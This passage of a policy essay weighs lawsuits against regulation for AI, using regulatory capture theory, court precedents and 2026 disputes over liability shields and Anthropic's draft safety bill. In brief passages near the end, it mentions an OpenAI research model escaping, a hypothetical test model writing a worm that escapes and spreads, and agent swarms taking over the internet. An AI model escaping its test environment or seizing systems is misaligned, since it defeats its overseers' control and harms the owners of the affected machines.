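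The ruling matters for AI because so much depends on how statutes define their terms. An agency could still find, on the evidence, that a model can break into a power company. But if a statute covered models that a company "deploys", a judge would decide whether that word included an internal test, possibly years after the agency had started enforcing the rule. Congress could avoid much of this by expressly giving the agency the power to define the term. Judges didn't always defer even under the old practice. In 2000, the Supreme Court ruled in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* that the FDA had no authority to regulate cigarettes.

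### Consistency

Lawsuits produce contradictory rulings that anyone can see. Florida courts reached opposite results on punitive damages in Autopilot cases within five months of each other. Two federal appeals courts disagreed for years over whether carmakers had to consider collisions when designing cars.

Agencies treat companies more evenly than courts do at any one time, but they change their rules when governments change. Successive Transportation Secretaries imposed, withdrew and reinstated the airbag requirement. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission barred internet providers from favouring some websites over others. It repealed those rules in 2017 and restored them in 2024. A federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025, relying on *Loper Bright*.

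A company can usually find out what an agency's current rule is, while a defendant in a novel lawsuit has no settled rule to look up. But a factory or a car design lasts longer than a government, so a rule that may be gone in four years is a weak reason to invest. When American truck makers were no longer required to install antilock brakes, their supplier's output fell almost to nothing.

Roberts thought *Chevron* had made the law less stable by allowing agencies to keep changing their reading of the same words. He may be right that statutes will now keep the same meaning for longer. But if judges settle on a narrow meaning, later agencies will be bound by it.

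The usual argument for a single federal rule is that companies would otherwise face fifty different sets of state law, and Frazier wants Congress to stop states from regulating AI for that reason. So far the states have differed less than he feared, at least on frontier models. California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a critical safety incident, so the gaps in that definition affect all three states.

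### Capture of agencies

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. A few companies each have a lot to gain from a rule and can afford to lobby for it, while each member of the public has too little at stake to notice. He tested the idea on the weight limits that US states set for lorries in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be looser in states with many farm lorries, whose owners wanted to carry heavy loads, and tighter where railways faced more competition from lorries.

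The Civil Aeronautics Board turned down all 79 applications to start a major airline, which closely fits Stigler's theory of regulatory capture. But the theory does not explain well why Congress then abolished the Board's controls, which most of the big airlines wanted to keep.

Daniel Carpenter, who studied the FDA's deadlines, and the historian David Moss proposed a stricter test for capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). It requires anyone alleging capture to state what the public interest called for, and to show that policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended and worked for the shift. They also distinguished severe capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from milder capture, in which a weakened rule still does some good.

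The 2018 law that pushed the FAA to delegate more work to manufacturers meets the test for capture, because manufacturers had lobbied for it for years and it weakened checks that the FAA was already failing to make. The FAA's decision to leave the 737 MAX flying after the first crash is less clear. Its staff accepted Boeing's view, but they may honestly have misjudged how well pilots would cope. The Atomic Energy Commission does not meet the test's requirement of intent, at least in its early years, because it promoted reactors on Congress's instructions and the utilities needed persuading.

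*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington research centre CSIS, compares state AI bills up to June 2026 and finds that the strictest failed, while modest ones that mirrored companies' existing practice became law. The pattern resembles NHTSA's later rules, which mostly required what carmakers were already doing. It doesn't prove capture, because legislators might have copied companies' practice for lack of anything better. Still, laws that match existing practice won't change much when they first take effect.

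### How companies gain the advantage in court

In his 1974 article *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, the law professor Marc Galanter explained how courts can favour one side even when no judge is biased. A company that expects hundreds of similar suits can accept losing some of them. It can settle the cases likely to set a precedent against it and fight the ones likely to set a precedent for it, so that over time the law shifts in its favour. An injured person who will sue only once cares only about her own case and will sensibly accept a settlement.

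GM settled with Cobalt drivers before the Meltons' lawyer took the ignition switch apart, and Tesla has kept most Autopilot cases away from juries. The tobacco companies instead refused to settle, which worked for forty years because they could outspend any single family. Plaintiffs began to win when they too became repeat players, backed by state treasuries or by law firms that handled thousands of asbestos claims. Those law firms then had interests of their own, and the claims they signed up in bulk took money that sicker people needed.

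Few cases now reach a public verdict. Galanter calculated in 2004 that trials had ended 11.5 per cent of federal civil cases in 1962 and 1.8 per cent in 2002. Companies can also use contracts to keep customers' disputes out of court. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that they could require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator individually rather than as a class. The law professor Imre Szalai found in 2019 that 81 of the 100 largest American companies had used arbitration clauses with consumers.

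OpenAI put an arbitration clause in its American consumer terms in 2023. Such a clause can keep a user's complaint out of court, but it can't bind attorneys general or third parties who never agreed to it, such as a business attacked by someone else's agent.

Companies can also influence courts more crudely, because many states elect their judges. In 2004 the head of the coal company Massey spent about $3 million to help a candidate win a seat on West Virginia's highest court while the company was preparing to appeal against a $50 million verdict. The new justice joined the three-to-two majority that overturned it. In *Caperton v. Massey* (2009) the Supreme Court held that he should have stepped aside. An industry would find it hard to repeat this in fifty states.

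### What AI companies asked for in 2026

These old disputes returned in September 2026. On the 12th, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to slow down. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the President, answered that they were free to do so without conditions. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports him saying that product liability and market pressure already disciplined the companies, and that they should stop asking for an antitrust waiver or an approval process that would replace product liability.

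Three days after the essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the best guarantee of safety was for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". He saw the proposed waiver as a step towards regulatory capture (Wright, 2026, *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). On television the next week, he said the companies wanted the government to give them a "liability shield" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

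That fairly describes what OpenAI supported in Illinois. Its preferred bill there, SB 3444, would have protected developers of frontier models from liability when their AI killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or did over $1 billion of property damage, Fortune (2026) reported in April. A developer would lose this protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, or if it failed to publish safety and transparency reports (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*).

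OpenAI also published a proposal for federal law in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the proposal for describing the pre-emption of state law in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors that would replace state law.

Bessent's description fits Anthropic much less well. The company opposed SB 3444, and its head of state policy called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Under the framework Anthropic (2026) published in June, federal rules would displace state law only on functions Congress chose to take over, such as testing for catastrophic risks, and compliance would not give a company "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability". The September essay proposed a different kind of exemption, "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", so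 that rival companies could discuss safety without breaking antitrust law. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company did not currently think even this waiver was necessary.

A waiver like that would not take away anyone's right to sue over an injury, but critics had other reasons to distrust it. The law professor Zephyr Teachout, in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), grouped it with the companies' requests for an AI-only regulator and for pre-emption of state laws, and argued that all three would free AI from ordinary law. Companies that may lawfully agree to slow down might also agree on other things, such as prices, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the two kinds of discussion apart.

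### The leaked bill

In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) said it would also pre-empt some state AI laws. Anthropic confirmed the draft and said it reflected the June framework.

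Some critics accused Anthropic of serving itself because its draft bill was too weak, and others because it reached too far. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thought the draft weaker than Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and said it could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. That is plausible, because the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June without meeting any such test. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks complained that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, because it counted any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier.

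Carpenter and Moss's account allows for both complaints. Companies sometimes use regulation to keep competitors out and sometimes work to weaken it, and one bill could serve both purposes.

A more serious weakness is how evaluators are paid. The draft would let AI companies pay the outside evaluators who check them, provided the payment did not depend on the result. The steamboat inspectors of 1838 worked on the same terms, earning five dollars whether or not the boiler passed, but they were still lenient because a captain could take his next inspection to someone else. The most important factor is who chooses the evaluator. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added evaluators working inside the companies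 and speed limits on AI that improves itself to the list of things a law should require.

### Would liability work better than rules?

Bessent and Sacks have a strong case on exemptions. The nearest precedent for Illinois's SB 3444 is the Price-Anderson liability cap, which Congress gave reactor owners in exchange for licences, compulsory insurance and money set aside for victims. The conditions reported for the Illinois bill were much lighter and left the developer to write its own safety reports. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that even a liability shield that requires companies to obey the rules can do harm, because a company protected from lawsuits has little reason to do more than the rules require, and nobody yet knows what good AI safety practice looks like.

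However, the administration had itself proposed protecting developers. On 20 March the White House released recommendations for federal AI legislation, which Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) describes as non-binding. One would have limited the penalties states could impose on developers when other people use their models to break the law. The law firm Proskauer (2026) compares its purpose to that of Section 230, the 1996 statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Bessent's refusal in September to absolve companies of responsibility is hard to reconcile with that proposal.

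Their larger claim, that liability would be enough without new rules, is less convincing. Bessent built his case on a researcher's warning of a 10 per cent chance of human extinction. Liability would do least against extinction, since no company could pay for it and nobody would be left to sue. Smaller disasters are also a problem for the argument. Amodei thinks that within a year a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that judges sometimes limit liability for enormous losses on the grounds that full liability is unfair, so a company might not owe the whole amount even if it could pay.

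Sacks is more consistent because he doesn't accept the premise. He told CBS News that the fears were becoming "a panic". If he is right, relying on lawsuits is cheaper because, as Shavell argues, courts cost little when few people get hurt. The disagreement is then mostly about how likely a catastrophe is, which we can't learn from the history of boilers and cigarettes.

But even for ordinary harms, Sacks's choice of product liability was awkward, since it would probably not have covered the escape of OpenAI's unreleased research model. Ordinary negligence could cover it. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues gave as their first example a model that writes a computer worm during testing, which escapes the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. Published warnings like that will make it harder for a developer to argue that nobody could have foreseen an escape from a test.

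European developers will face both regulation and lawsuits. The EU is about to treat software as a product under strict liability, and Constantin presents this as Europe having already reached Sacks's conclusion. But the EU kept the AI Act and dropped only its separate AI liability directive.

*The Real AI Fear* (Kessler, 2026), a Wall Street Journal column, argues that liability pushes companies towards safety better than regulation does. BMW and Mercedes had German approval for cars whose drivers could look away from the road until the car alerted them to take over. Both paused the feature in 2026 and went back to systems that need a watchful driver. They cited costs, but Kessler is convinced that they feared paying for crashes that would otherwise be the driver's fault. If so, liability changed what they sold, but it isn't obvious that it made anyone safer, because the companies kept automating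 the driving and handed responsibility back to the driver. George McGee was using a system that needs a watchful driver when his Tesla killed Naibel Benavides Leon.

### A false choice?

Marcus agrees with Bessent and Sacks that AI companies should pay for the damage they do. He objects to using that as an argument against regulation, and notes that aviation has both regulation and liability. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, made the same point about cars, medicines and finance, which have government standards, checks on compliance, incident reporting and liability.

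Every older industry in the table ended up with both liability and regulation, whichever came first, because each left something undone. Marcus goes too far when he says that liability is pointless without the right regulation. The Meltons' lawsuit exposed a defect that NHTSA had looked at but did not act on, and the states' suits led to restrictions on cigarette advertising eleven years before the FDA gained any power over it.

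Having both courts and agencies doesn't settle how they should fit together. A federal rule can defeat a lawsuit, as one did in *Geier*, so the clause on pre-emption may matter more to companies than the safety requirements around it. In *Courts Can Address AI Harms Before Regulators Do*, a podcast recorded in November, the law professors Abraham and Sharkey argue against waiting for regulators. Courts need no new statute to hear a negligence claim, and in the United States nearly all the legal pressure on OpenAI since July has come from lawsuits and state investigations.

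Van der Merwe and colleagues would still pick regulation if they had to choose. The record supports them on disasters that no company could pay for, but less so on everyday harm, where agencies missed defects that lawyers later found. They think lawsuits work worst for harms spread thinly across society, such as AI-made lies during an election, where no voter could prove a loss worth suing over. The closest thing to a counterexample is tobacco, where the states recovered money for a harm spread across millions of people, but only because they had paid the medical bills themselves and could show a judge the total.
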